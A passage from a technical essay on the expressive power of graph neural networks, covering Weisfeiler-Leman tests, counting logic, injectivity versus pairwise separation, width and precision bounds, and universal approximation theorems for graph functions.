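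The test misses the difference because the reversal can be moved to another edge without changing the graph. Pick a node and two of its edges, and rename the node's copies by switching whether each of the two edges is chosen. Every choice still has an even number of edges, and the graph is the same as before, but a reversal on one of the two edges has moved to the other. A $k$-tuple contains copies of at most $k$ of the $k+1$ original nodes, so the reversal can always be placed on an edge of a node with no copies in the tuple. The test replaces entries one at a time, and the reversal can be moved after each replacement to avoid the new tuple.

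These complete-graph examples have $(k+1)2^{k-1}$ nodes at level $k$. Cai, Fürer and Immerman's theorem, as Grohe states it, gives examples in which the number of nodes grows only in proportion to $k$ and every node has three neighbors.

### The match with counting logic

The same 1992 paper linked the test to logic. Let $C_k$ be the set of first-order formulas that use at most $k$ variables, which can be reused within a formula, and that may contain quantifiers of the form "there are at least $p$ nodes such that". For $k\ge 2$, k-WL fails to separate two graphs exactly when both satisfy the same sentences of $C_k$.

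Counting quantifiers reduce the number of variables that some properties need. "Every node has at least $d$ neighbors" needs two variables with them, $\forall x\,\exists^{\ge d}y\,E(x,y)$, and at least $d+1$ without them. Other properties need more than two variables even with counting quantifiers. "There is a triangle" needs three, because two-variable sentences cannot distinguish the six-cycle from two triangles. "There are four mutually adjacent nodes" needs four, because three-variable sentences cannot distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

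| Logic | Graph-learning name | Folklore name | A pair it leaves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_2$ | 1-WL, 2-WL | 1-WL | Six-cycle and two triangles |
| $C_3$ | 3-WL | 2-WL | Rook's graph and Shrikhande graph |
| $C_4$ | 4-WL | 3-WL | The 40-node pair from the complete graph on five nodes |

The logic column is the safest guide when a paper doesn't make its numbering clear. Depending on the numbering, it can be right to say that either "2-WL" or "3-WL" fails on strongly regular graphs (regular graphs with fixed numbers of common neighbors, like the two 16-node ones).

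### The default in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this definition when they introduce new networks. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* uses it to show that networks that read random walks through a graph are strictly less expressive than message passing if the walks miss some nodes or edges. Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, asks whether running the test on a graph's *line graph* helps. The line graph has a node for every edge of the original graph, and it joins two nodes if their corresponding edges share an end.

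Whether it helps to run $k$-WL on line graphs instead of the original graphs depends on $k$. Color refinement loses distinguishing power on line graphs. The triangle and the star with three leaves have the same line graph, and Yang shows that color refinement loses other pairs too. For connected graphs other than those two, 3-WL is strictly more powerful on line graphs than on the original graphs. For example, 3-WL on line graphs separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. It also separates a Cai-Fürer-Immerman pair built from the complete graph on five nodes, which 4-WL cannot do. But 4-WL separates a different pair that 3-WL on line graphs does not, so these two tests are incomparable, like the degree and triangle architectures.

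Yang also runs the test on BREC, a benchmark of 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs, and it separates 359 of them. A neural version with untrained weights separates the same pairs. Such scores are useful, but they rank tests that expressive power only partially orders. If two tests each separate pairs that the other misses, which one scores higher may depend only on which pairs the benchmark includes.

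### What distinguishing power leaves open

The definition is appealing because its theorems depend only on the form of the layer. They don't require a dataset, task or training procedure, and no later improvement in training can overturn them. A fixed reference such as k-WL also makes many direct comparisons unnecessary, because the order is transitive. If one architecture matches 3-WL and another matches 1-WL, the first is more expressive.

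A network distinguishes two graphs if its outputs for them differ at all, so outputs of 0 and 0.000001 count the same as outputs of 0 and 1. In their proof, Xu and colleagues number the possible feature values and encode the $i$-th one as $N^{-i}$, where $N$ is larger than any multiset in question. With $N=10$, the twentieth value becomes $10^{-20}$. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds $10^{-20}$ to $0.1$ gets $0.1$. Two neighborhoods that differ only in the twentieth value therefore have the same computed sum, even though their exact sums differ. Xu and colleagues leave open how close together a network's vectors lie.

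The definition also doesn't determine which functions an architecture can compute. Message-passing networks with a global readout separate the same pairs of graphs as the logic $C_2$. But in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2*, Hauke and Wałęga (2026) found a property that one such network recognizes on graphs of every size and no $C_2$ formula expresses. A directed graph has this property if its edges form a strict linear order, meaning the nodes can be lined up so that each has edges to exactly the later ones. They also built a version for undirected graphs, settling a question that had been open for five years. These results are consistent with equal distinguishing power because, for any one linear order and any one graph that isn't a linear order, some $C_2$ formula tells them apart, but the formula has to grow with the graphs.

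## One network or a whole architecture

A $C_2$ formula that tells a linear order from another graph has to grow with the graphs. Distinguishing power allows a similar freedom, because we may pick a new instance for every pair. Let $P$ be a set of pairs of graphs that color refinement separates. Two claims about an architecture $\mathcal A$ are easy to confuse:

$$\text{pairwise separation:}\quad \forall (G,H)\in P\ \ \exists N\in\mathcal A:\ N(G)\neq N(H)$$

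$$\text{injectivity:}\quad \exists N\in\mathcal A\ \ \forall (G,H)\in P:\ N(G)\neq N(H)$$

Pairwise separation and injectivity differ only in the order of "for all" ($\forall$) and "there exists" ($\exists$). Pairwise separation allows a different network for each pair of graphs, while injectivity requires one network that separates every pair. Injectivity therefore implies pairwise separation, but the converse doesn't follow. Injectivity here is relative to color refinement, so the network only has to separate graphs that color refinement separates. No message-passing network is injective on all non-isomorphic graphs, because none separates the six-cycle from the two triangles.

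### When many networks add up to one

If $P$ is finite and width is unlimited, pairwise separation implies injectivity, because networks can run side by side. For example, the one-layer networks with $b=0$ and $b=-3$ each merge a pair that the other separates. A network of width two that contains both gives $(10,0)$, $(10,1)$, $(7,0)$ and $(9,0)$ for the path, the star, the three-node path and the triangle, so it separates all four. If the networks differ in depth, the shorter one can copy its vectors forward until the longer one finishes. Graphs with at most $n$ nodes and features from a finite list form only finitely many pairs, so one network can separate every pair that the architecture can separate, though this construction may make it enormously wide.

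The argument breaks down if graphs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one graph consists of two paths of ten nodes each, and another consists of a path of nine nodes and a path of eleven. After four rounds of color refinement, both graphs have four nodes at each distance from zero to three from an end, and four nodes further in that share a color. A network with four layers therefore gives the two graphs the same output, whatever its weights. The fifth round distinguishes them, because the middle node of the nine-node path has two neighbors that are three steps from an end, and no node in the other graph does. For any greater fixed depth, longer paths give the same result.

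It also breaks down if features can be arbitrary real numbers, even for tiny inputs. Suppose a node has two neighbors, each with one real number as its feature, and the network applies a function $f$ to each number and adds the results. With $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the multisets $\{\!\{0.5,0.5\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{0.4,0.6\}\!\}$ both give 1. With $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ they give 0 and 0.1. For every pair of different multisets, some ReLU network gives different sums, but *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) proves that no single ReLU network does so for all pairs. If $f$ is a ReLU network, it is made up of finitely many linear pieces. When both numbers lie inside one piece, raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount keeps them on that piece and leaves the sum unchanged. A wider network can have more and shorter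 pieces, but the same argument applies.

### What belongs to an architecture

Both claims also depend on what the set $\mathcal A$ contains, and authors define this set differently. Subramonian and colleagues define an architecture by the operations in each layer and the types of activation, but not by the number of layers. Kostylev defines it as a network whose number of layers, dimensions and layer formula are fixed but whose weights are not.

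If an architecture includes networks of every depth, the sum architecture separates the two ten-node paths from the nine- and eleven-node paths, because five layers are enough. If depth is part of the architecture, the four-layer version fails and the five-layer version is a different architecture. With depth fixed, no single architecture matches color refinement. Kostylev's theorem on the match applies to the class of networks of all depths, and the number of layers used in its proof depends on the two graphs.

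### The width that injectivity needs

To match color refinement, Morris and colleagues gave different colors linearly independent vectors. Since $n$ nodes can have $n$ colors, the vectors may need $n$ entries, which means a network of width 1,000 for graphs of 1,000 nodes. *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* (Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas, 2024) reports that the width used in practice is usually a few hundred, whatever the size of the graph.

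Their weights also depend on the graph. The thresholds 22 and 15 in the last section worked because the only sums were 21 and 12. If another graph has a node with neighbors $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$, its sum is 11, which is below both thresholds, like 12. The network then gives $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{a,b,b\}\!\}$ the same vector. So the construction proves pairwise separation, but it doesn't give one network that works for all graphs.

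*Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduces the messages to the order of $\log n$ bits by choosing some weights at random. For example, to distinguish the earlier multisets $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ and $\{\!\{a,b,b\}\!\}$, the network can give each color a random bit and have every node send the bit of its color. The two sums are $2r_a+r_b$ and $r_a+2r_b$, which differ exactly when $r_a\neq r_b$, and this happens with probability one half. If each message contains ten independent random bits, the probability that all ten pairs of sums match is $1/1024$. The same reasoning works for any two different multisets. Storing truly random bits for every possible color would take too many weights, so the network computes pseudorandom bits from a short random seed. The part of each layer that combines the messages then needs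 a number of weights that grows only like a power of $\log n$. Aamand and colleagues also prove that messages can't be shorter than the order of $\log n$ bits.

Amir and colleagues showed that one number per node is enough if the activation function is analytic and not a polynomial. An analytic function agrees with its Taylor series near every point. Sigmoid and tanh are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. If the features come from a countable set, then for almost any choice of weights, a single network of width one separates every pair of graphs with at most $n$ nodes that color refinement separates in $T$ rounds. The exceptions have total volume zero in the space of weights. This is injectivity, which is stronger than pairwise separation, and it requires no search for the weights.

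Bravo and colleagues found a simpler proof, which explains why one number can do the work of $n$. Neighbor counts are whole numbers, so the codes for colors only have to be linearly independent over the *rational* numbers, and the real line contains infinitely many such codes. Square roots of primes are an example. With $a=\sqrt2$ and $b=\sqrt3$,

$$\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}\mapsto 2\sqrt2+\sqrt3\approx 4.560,\qquad \{\!\{a,b,b\}\!\}\mapsto \sqrt2+2\sqrt3\approx 4.878.$$

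No other whole-number counts of $a$ and $b$ give either sum. The node adds $n$ times its own code, which we can recognize because it is the only one with a coefficient of at least $n$. Different colors get different numbers, but these numbers may no longer be independent over the rationals, so the next layer might fail to distinguish them.

The activation function restores the independence. We multiply each result $x_i$ by a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and apply the sigmoid $\sigma$. Independence fails only if $\lambda_1\sigma(\gamma x_1)+\dots+\lambda_k\sigma(\gamma x_k)=0$ for some rational coefficients $\lambda_i$ that are not all zero. For given coefficients, the left side is an analytic function of $\gamma$ that isn't zero everywhere, so it is zero for only finitely many values of $\gamma$ in the interval. There are only countably many lists of rational coefficients, so independence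 fails for at most countably many values of $\gamma$.

| Construction | Message per node | Do the weights depend on the graph? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Order of $n$ numbers | Yes | None on randomness |
| Aamand and colleagues | Order of $\log n$ bits | No, but some are random | Small chance of error |
| Amir and colleagues, Bravo and colleagues | One real number | No | Analytic activation, exact arithmetic |

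A single real number can hold unlimited information, so a network of width one relies on numerical precision. Bravo and colleagues ran the sigmoid network with 50 random values of $\gamma$ on two collections of 300 random graphs each, with 50 to 250 nodes per graph. In each collection, the network reproduced color refinement on every graph for at least 44 of the 50 values. On graphs with up to 3,000 nodes, the number of bits the network needed grew roughly like $\log n$, the same order as the lower bound on message length.

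The choice of activation matters less in practice than in the theorems. Amir and colleagues compared three-layer networks with three rounds of color refinement on 600 benchmark graphs. With tanh, SiLU or sine, the networks' node colors matched those from color refinement on all 600 graphs, even at width one. With ReLU, they differed on 17 graphs at width one, 5 at width 50 and none at width 100. With the smooth activations, typical distances between nodes with different colors were about 0.1, but the smallest were about $10^{-7}$.

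If features are arbitrary real vectors, one number is no longer enough, even with a smooth activation. Amir and colleagues show that, for multisets of at most $n$ vectors with $d$ entries each, a random layer of width $2nd+1$ is injective, and no layer narrower than $nd$ can be. For an atom with up to four neighbors, each described by three coordinates, 25 numbers are enough and at least 12 are needed.

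### What one round costs with fixed weights

Width alone is thus a poor measure of the resources a network uses, because higher precision can make up for a smaller width. Cui and colleagues instead count the bits that cross an edge in one layer, which is $wp$ for a message of $w$ numbers with $p$ bits each. They ask how many layers a network needs for a single round of color refinement. A node's *type* is its own color together with the multiset of its neighbors' colors. The network has to choose new colors from a list of $C$ so that two nodes get the same color exactly when they have the same type.

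Suppose the weights are the same for all graphs, the network never errs, and the list of names is short in the sense that $\log C$ is much smaller than the number of edges $m$. Then on some graphs with diameter $D$ the depth $d$ must satisfy

$$d=\Omega\!\left(D+\frac{m}{wp}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". With a million edges and messages of 64 numbers with 32 bits each, $m/(wp)$ is about 488.

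The proof starts from a problem in communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together. In the Equality problem, Alice and Bob each have a string of $m$ bits and must determine whether the strings are equal. To always be right, they must exchange at least $m$ bits. With fewer, there would be more strings than possible exchanges. Two different strings $s$ and $t$ would then lead to the same exchange when both parties hold $s$ as when both hold $t$. That exchange would also occur when Alice holds $s$ and Bob holds $t$, so they would wrongly conclude that their strings are equal.

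Cui and colleagues turn the strings into a graph:

1. Alice writes her bits in a square table. She makes a node $w_i$ for each row and two nodes, $u_j$ and $v_j$, for each column. If the bit in row $i$ and column $j$ is 0, she connects $w_i$ to $u_j$, and if it is 1, to $v_j$. For the string 0110, with rows 01 and 10, she connects $w_1$ to $u_1$ and $v_2$, and $w_2$ to $v_1$ and $u_2$.
2. She connects all these nodes to a hub. Bob does the same with his string, and a long path joins the two hubs.
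3. Extra nodes adjust the degrees so that $w_1$, $w_2$, $u_1$ and so on all have different degrees, with the same degree for the same role on both sides.

In the first round of color refinement, each node's color therefore identifies its role. In the second round, the color of $w_i$ records row $i$ of the table. In the third round, the hub's color records all the rows, so the two hubs get the same color exactly when the strings are equal.

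Suppose that a network of depth $d$ can carry out any one round. Alice and Bob run it three times, each computing the vectors on their own half of the graph. Only one edge connects the halves, so they exchange on the order of $dwp$ bits, plus about $\log C$ bits to compare the final colors of the hubs. This solves Equality, so $dwp$ must be at least of order $m$, which gives the term $m/(wp)$.

The diameter term comes from the distance between the hubs. If the three runs together have fewer layers than half that distance, the color of Alice's hub depends only on her string and the color of Bob's hub only on his. For the colors to match if and only if the strings are equal, each of the $2^m$ strings would then need its own color, and the list of names is too short for that.

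This bound applies only when the network has to replace each node's long description of its type with a short name that is consistent across the whole graph. GIN avoids this step because its node values can have as many digits as they need, so a node can use the full description as its new color. GIN can therefore use one layer per round, and the same weights for all graphs up to a given size, without contradicting the bound.

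One way to do this is to collect the types in one place. Cui and colleagues mark one node as a root and number each node's edges. The network builds a tree from the root, sends all types up it, sorts them, and sends the new names back down. This takes on the order of $D+m\log C/(wp)$ layers, close to the lower bound. Nobody knows whether ordinary message passing, without a root or numbered edges, can do as well.

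### Weights chosen for each graph, and random weights

When the weights are chosen after seeing the graph, the one-layer network can give each color a code of $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ bits, because at most $n$ colors occur. For 1,000 nodes, the messages take 10 bits. At most $n$ types occur too, so the weights can contain a table that maps each type to its new name.

To find these weights, Cui and colleagues consider a procedure that adapts them to a graph by passing information only along the graph's edges, as when several machines each store part of it. The procedure needs at least on the order of $D/d+m/(dwp)$ adaptation rounds. A one-layer network with the 2,048-bit messages above would again need about 488 rounds, up to a constant. The bound doesn't apply to a central computer that has the whole graph.

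Random weights help if we accept occasional errors, because a random function that assigns each type a name rarely gives two types the same one. One layer is enough if there are at least $3n^2/(2p_f)$ possible names, where $p_f$ is the chance of failure. For 1,000 nodes and a 1 percent chance of failure, that is 150 million names, or 28 bits per message. If there are only about as many names as nodes, the depth must again grow with the diameter.

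The order of quantifiers matters here too. The guarantee is that for every graph, most random draws of the weights succeed. If a single draw succeeded on all graphs, we could fix that draw, and the lower bound for fixed weights would apply to it. All the lower bounds come from specially constructed graphs, and Cui and colleagues leave open whether typical graphs are as hard.

### Depth times width

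*What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (Loukas, 2020) had already applied this kind of counting to more familiar problems. Its networks may use any functions in their layers and give every node a unique identifier, so the limits of color refinement do not apply. The only restriction is that a message consists of $w$ numbers of about $\log n$ bits each. Even so, for several problems the product of depth and width $w$ must grow like a power of the number of nodes $n$.

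Detecting a cycle of four nodes is one example. Take a graph on $n$ nodes that has no such cycle but as many edges as possible, which is on the order of $n^{3/2}$. Alice and Bob each get a copy, delete some of the edges, and connect every node to its twin in the other copy. The combined graph has a four-cycle exactly when some edge survives in both copies. To find out whether one does, they must exchange on the order of $n^{3/2}$ bits, and only $n$ edges connect the copies. Each carries about $w\log n$ bits per layer, so

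$$d\,w=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n}{\log n}\right).$$

For odd cycles of five or more nodes, the bound rises to $n/\log n$. These bounds also apply to a single instance that is right on every graph of a given size. If we could choose different weights for each graph, a network that ignores its input and always gives the same answer would be enough.

### What a model can represent and what training finds

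Subramonian and colleagues object that comparisons with k-WL assume ideal weights. This objection applies only to the positive half of the theorems, where a suitable network exists but training may never reach it. The impossibility results hold for any weights, so every message-passing network, trained or not, gives the six-cycle and the two triangles the same output.

Defenders of the architecture-wide definition can reply that expressive power is meant to exclude training. Suppose a network predicts the same toxicity for a harmful molecule and a harmless one. If color refinement can't separate the two molecules, more data or a better optimizer won't help, and the model needs other features or another form of layer. If some network with that architecture does separate them, the training may be at fault, or the network may be too small. A definition that included the learned weights would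 not distinguish these cases.

This reply is convincing only if "some instance" means one that somebody could build and run. An instance with exponentially many weights, or with node values that differ only in the twentieth decimal place, is little help in diagnosing a real network. Limiting depth, width and precision resolves much of the objection without having to consider how the network is trained.

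A trained classifier doesn't need to be injective. A network that sorts molecules into toxic and harmless can give two toxic molecules the same output without losing accuracy. It only has to separate molecules with different labels, so a trained network that merges many of the colors may have learned exactly what the task requires.

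## Approximating target functions

The correct labels in such a task are the values of a function that assigns "toxic" or "harmless" to each molecule, and training looks for a network that reproduces this function. Approximation power is the range of functions that an architecture can reproduce in this way. Let $X$ be a set of graphs and $f$ an invariant function on $X$ whose values are numbers or vectors. An architecture $\mathcal A$ approximates $f$ on $X$ if

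$$\forall\varepsilon>0\ \ \exists N\in\mathcal A\ \ \forall G\in X:\ \lVert N(G)-f(G)\rVert<\varepsilon.$$

A single instance must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on every graph in $X$, though a smaller $\varepsilon$ may require a different instance. The approximation power of $\mathcal A$ on $X$, written $\overline{\mathcal A}$, is the set of all functions that $\mathcal A$ approximates on $X$.

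An architecture is *universal* for a class of functions if it can approximate every continuous function in that class. Researchers use the word for two classes. The larger one contains all continuous invariant functions on $X$, and the smaller one contains only those that *respect color refinement*, meaning that $f(G)=f(H)$ whenever color refinement fails to separate $G$ from $H$. The number of edges respects color refinement because it is half the sum of the degrees, but the number of triangles does not, since color refinement fails to separate the six-cycle, which has 0 triangles, from the two triangles, which have 2. Message passing gives both graphs the same output, so its triangle count is off by at least 1 on one of them. It therefore can't be universal for the larger class, and the most we can hope for is the smaller one.

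The same limit applies to any architecture. If none of its instances separates $G$ from $H$, any function that its instances can approximate arbitrarily well must also take the same value on both graphs. Azizian and Lelarge (2020), in *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, call this direction straightforward. The converse, that an architecture can approximate *every* continuous function that takes the same value on any two graphs the architecture cannot separate, is harder to prove and more useful.

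### A proof for finitely many graphs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*, proved the converse for architectures that separate all non-isomorphic graphs. For a finite list of graphs the proof is short, and it works just as well for weaker architectures if the target respects what they fail to separate:

1. For every two graphs on the list with different target values, pick an instance that separates them. Run these instances side by side, as in the last section, to get one long vector $h(G)$ that differs whenever the targets do.
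2. For each vector $v$ that occurs, compute the distance $d_v(G)=\sum_i|h_i(G)-v_i|$. A feed-forward network can do this because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.
3. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between two different vectors. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-d_v(G)/\delta)$ is 1 if $G$ has the vector $v$ and 0 if it has any other.
4. Multiply each of these indicators by the target value that belongs to $v$, and add the results.

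For the four graphs in the last section, the width-two network gave $(10,0)$ for the four-node path, $(10,1)$ for the star, $(7,0)$ for the three-node path and $(9,0)$ for the triangle. Suppose the target is the diameter, which is 3, 2, 2 and 1 respectively. The smallest distance between any two of these vectors is 1. The star's distances from the four vectors are 1, 0, 4 and 2, so its indicators are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the output is 2, the star's diameter.

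The network's output is exact on a finite list of graphs, but the network is a lookup table with an entry for each vector. The 12,005,168 non-isomorphic graphs with ten nodes make about 72 trillion pairs. The one-number network of Amir and colleagues could replace the trillions of instances that separate these pairs, but the table may still need millions of entries. The proof does not guarantee accuracy on graphs outside the list.

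### Infinitely many graphs

If node features are real numbers, even graphs with two nodes form an infinite set, so a finite table can't cover them. The general proof uses the Stone-Weierstrass theorem. The version in *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Keriven and Peyré, 2019) applies to a set of continuous real-valued functions on a compact space. The set must contain a nonzero constant and be closed under sums, products and multiplication by real numbers. It can then approximate every continuous function on the space if and only if, for every two distinct points, it contains a function that takes different values at them.

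A space is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it contains a finite number of sets that also cover it. Graphs with at most $n$ nodes and features between 0 and 1 form a compact set, because there are finitely many patterns of edges and the possible features for each pattern form a closed box.

ReLU networks allow a more direct argument because they can compute maxima exactly, as $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, and minima similarly. Let $f$ be a continuous real-valued target function that takes the same value on any two inputs the architecture cannot separate.

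1. For any two graphs $G$ and $H$, some network matches $f$ at both. If an instance $h$ separates them, we rescale it and add a constant. For example, if $h$ gives 10 and 9 and the targets are 3 and 1, then $2h-17$ is right on both. If no instance separates them, $f(G)=f(H)$, and a constant will do.
2. Fix $G$. The network for $G$ and $H$ is continuous, so it stays above $f-\varepsilon$ in some region around $H$. Finitely many such regions cover $X$. The maximum of their networks is above $f-\varepsilon$ everywhere and still equals $f(G)$ at $G$.
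3. This maximum is below $f+\varepsilon$ in some region around $G$. Again, finitely many of these regions cover $X$, and the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

Compactness guarantees that finitely many pieces are enough but does not bound their number, so the proof gives no upper bound on the size of the network.

Published proofs mostly apply the Stone-Weierstrass theorem itself, which requires a class of functions that separates points and is closed under multiplication. No invariant function separates isomorphic graphs, so *A Simple Proof of the Universality of Invariant/Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) merges graphs at distance zero into a single point. Networks are also not closed under multiplication in general. Keriven and Peyré first allow products, then return to ordinary networks through the identity $\cos a\cos b=\tfrac12\cos(a+b)+\tfrac12\cos(a-b)$,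 which turns a product of cosine networks into a sum.

### Universal networks and the tensors they need

Approximation theorems for graph neural networks predate the comparison with color refinement. According to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Scarselli and colleagues proved one for infinitely deep message passing, covering functions of the tree formed by a node's repeated messages. The 2019 theorems cover all invariant functions, so they require networks that go beyond message passing.

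Invariant graph networks use tensors of order $k$, which store a vector for every $k$-tuple of nodes. Each layer applies a linear map that commutes with renumbering the nodes, followed by a nonlinear function. There are 15 independent linear maps of this kind from matrices to matrices, regardless of the number of nodes, so the same weights work for graphs of any size.

*On the Universality of Invariant Networks* (Maron et al., 2019) proves that, for any group of permutations, invariant networks can approximate every continuous invariant function on a compact set. The proof builds the target from invariant polynomials, and a polynomial of degree $d$ takes tensors of order $d$. A theorem of Noether caps the order at $N(N-1)/2$ for an input with $N$ entries. A ten-node graph has an adjacency matrix with 100 entries, so the cap is 4,950, and a tensor of that order is far too large to store. The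 paper also proves that some groups need an order of at least $(N-2)/2$. Its example is the alternating group, which contains the permutations made of an even number of swaps. This lower bound doesn't settle what graphs need, because renumbering a graph's nodes corresponds to a different group.

Keriven and Peyré needed only a single hidden layer and extended the result to functions with an output at each node. Their theorem also covers graphs of all sizes up to a maximum with one set of weights, whereas Maron and colleagues fix the size. But it gives no upper bound on the tensor order.

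Azizian and Lelarge asked what networks can approximate if the order stays fixed. For functions of whole graphs, the answer matches the Weisfeiler-Leman tests exactly:

| Architecture | Approximates the continuous functions that respect |
|---|---|
| Message passing | color refinement |
| Order-$k$ tensors, linear layers ($k\ge2$) | $k$-WL |
| Order-$k$ tensors, folklore layers ($k\ge2$) | $(k+1)$-WL |

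A folklore layer of order 2 follows the folklore test on pairs, but it multiplies a term for $(i,l)$ by a term for $(l,j)$ and sums over $l$, as in a matrix product. This is enough to count triangles. The square of the adjacency matrix gives the number of common neighbors of every two nodes, and adding up the entries that belong to edges counts each triangle 6 times. The total is 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the six-cycle. Linear layers of order 2 store as many numbers, but their triangle count is off by at least 1 on one of the two graphs.

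Order $n$ is also enough to approximate every invariant function on graphs with $n$ nodes, because $n$-WL separates all non-isomorphic graphs of that size. This is impractical even for ten nodes, where a tensor of order $n$ has ten billion entries.

Geerts and Reutter (2022), in *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, took the number of layers into account. On graphs of a fixed size, message passing with $t$ layers can approximate the node functions that give the same value to any nodes that $t$ rounds of color refinement cannot distinguish. For functions of whole graphs, a readout follows the $t$ layers. For example, four rounds cannot distinguish a graph made of two ten-node paths from one made of a nine-node path and an eleven-node path, but five rounds can. If the target is the size of the largest connected component, which is 10 in the first graph and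 11 in the second, every four-layer network has an error of at least 0.5 on one of them, while five-layer networks can approximate the target arbitrarily well on both.

We can also bound the expressive power of a new architecture by writing its layer as a formula with sums over nodes and counting the index variables. Formulas with $k+1$ variables can't separate more graphs or nodes than the folklore version of $k$-WL, so they can't approximate more functions either. Counting triangles takes three variables. Counting walks of length three takes only two, because we can sum over one node at a time and reuse the variable names. A layer that multiplies by the third power of the adjacency matrix is therefore no more expressive than color refinement.

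These limits show up in experiments. Chen and colleagues tested networks on graphs of 41 nodes in a ring, with each node also connected to the nodes $k$ steps away. The task was to identify which of ten values of $k$ a graph has. Every node has four neighbors, so color refinement cannot separate the classes, and GIN scored 10 percent, the same as guessing. Their own network, which multiplies matrices, scored between 10 and 80 percent over ten runs. The best run shows that the architecture can classify most of the graphs correctly, but training didn't reliably find weights that do so.

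### What the equivalence needs

The argument requires that $X$ is compact, that the target is continuous, and that we can join the outputs of instances and then apply a feed-forward network.

Compactness requires graphs of bounded size. Take graphs without edges, with the same feature at every node, and let the target be 1 if the number of nodes $n$ is odd and 0 if it is even. A single network with a sum readout can separate all these graphs by giving a different output for every $n$. But the nodes have no neighbors, so their vectors don't depend on $n$, and the output of a ReLU network with a sum readout is a piecewise linear function of $n$ with finitely many pieces. The last piece is a straight line, which can't stay within less than 0.5 of values that alternate between 0 and 1. A large enough network can match the target on graphs of up to 100 nodes, but no network of this kind matches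 it for all $n$.

Compactness also requires a closed and bounded set of features. Consider graphs with a single node whose feature is a real number $x$. The output of any ReLU network is a straight line in $x$ once $x$ is large enough, so it misses the target $\sin x$ by at least 1 somewhere, though networks can approximate $\sin x$ closely on any bounded interval. The set must also be closed, because if $0 < x \le 1$, the target $1/x$ is continuous but grows without limit near 0, while the network's output stays bounded.

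The target function must be continuous. Suppose a graph has two connected nodes with features between 0 and 1, and the target is 1 if the features are equal and 0 otherwise. Color refinement can distinguish any two such graphs that have different target values. But a network with continuous layers gives almost the same output for two equal features as for two different features that are close enough, so its worst-case error is at least 0.5. Geerts and Reutter leave continuity out of their statement of the theorem, which is harmless only if there are finitely many possible features.

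An example shows why the outputs have to be joined. Suppose each instance of an architecture uses either the number of nodes or the number of edges, but never both, and can apply any feed-forward network to that number. For any two graphs that differ in either number, some instance separates them. Suppose also that the target is the number of nodes minus the number of edges. It is 2 for a graph with three nodes and one edge, 0 for a triangle, and 3 for a graph with four nodes and one edge. An instance that uses the number of nodes gives the first two graphs the same output, so it is off by at least 1 on one of them. An instance that uses the number of edges gives the first and third graphs the same output, so it is off by at least 0.5 on one of them. Real architectures meet the condition if their width is unlimited. Azizian and Lelarge let the width grow with the number of nodes and leave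 open how fast it has to grow.

The final feed-forward network matters even in a simple case. If the output can only be $am+b$, where $m$ is the number of edges, then for graphs with one, two and three edges and targets 0, 1 and 0, the error is again at least 0.5, even though any nonzero $a$ gives the three graphs different outputs. Two ReLU units remove the error, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(m-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m-2)$ equals exactly 0, 1 and 0 on these graphs. An architecture that fails one of these conditions may therefore approximate fewer functions than another that separates the same graphs.

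### Separating graphs and computing functions

Cui and colleagues object to inferring what a network can compute from the graphs it separates, partly because theorists judge other models differently. They judge recurrent networks, for example, by whether they can simulate a Turing machine. Azizian and Lelarge had made a similar complaint in 2020. They thought that results about pairs of graphs were of little help for learning, because each pair may need its own network, and they offered their approximation theorem as the remedy.

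On a compact set of graphs, I think the theorem does answer the complaint. If two architectures $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ both meet the conditions, then

$$\mathcal A\preceq\mathcal B\iff\overline{\mathcal A}\subseteq\overline{\mathcal B},$$

where $\preceq$ compares the pairs from $X$ that each architecture separates. If $\mathcal B$ separates every pair that $\mathcal A$ does, then any function that $\mathcal A$ approximates respects the blind spots of $\mathcal B$, so $\mathcal B$ approximates it too. In the other direction, suppose $\mathcal B$ approximates everything that $\mathcal A$ does. It then approximates any instance of $\mathcal A$ that separates two graphs, and a close enough approximation separates them as well. The comparison by pairs and the comparison by functions therefore rank the architectures in the same order. For graphs of bounded size, it is too strong to say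 that distinguishing power has nothing to do with computing functions.

The theorems don't answer the part of the objection about the resources a network needs. A lookup table with twelve million entries counts as a success, and so does a network whose width nobody can bound. Cui and colleagues instead limit the bits in each message and the computing power of each node. They show that, with suitable preprocessing and powerful enough nodes, a network of width $w$ can compute any computable function of a graph with small features in a depth on the order of $D+m/w$, where $D$ is the diameter and $m$ the number of edges. That is roughly the depth needed to send the whole graph to a single node. In this setting the network can separate every two non-isomorphic graphs, so comparing such networks by the pairs they separate would rank them all equally. They would differ only in depth, width and the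 work each node does.

They also list the gap between computing a function and learning it as an open problem. The approximation theorems don't help with this problem, because they only show that a network approximating the target function exists.

### Graphs of every size

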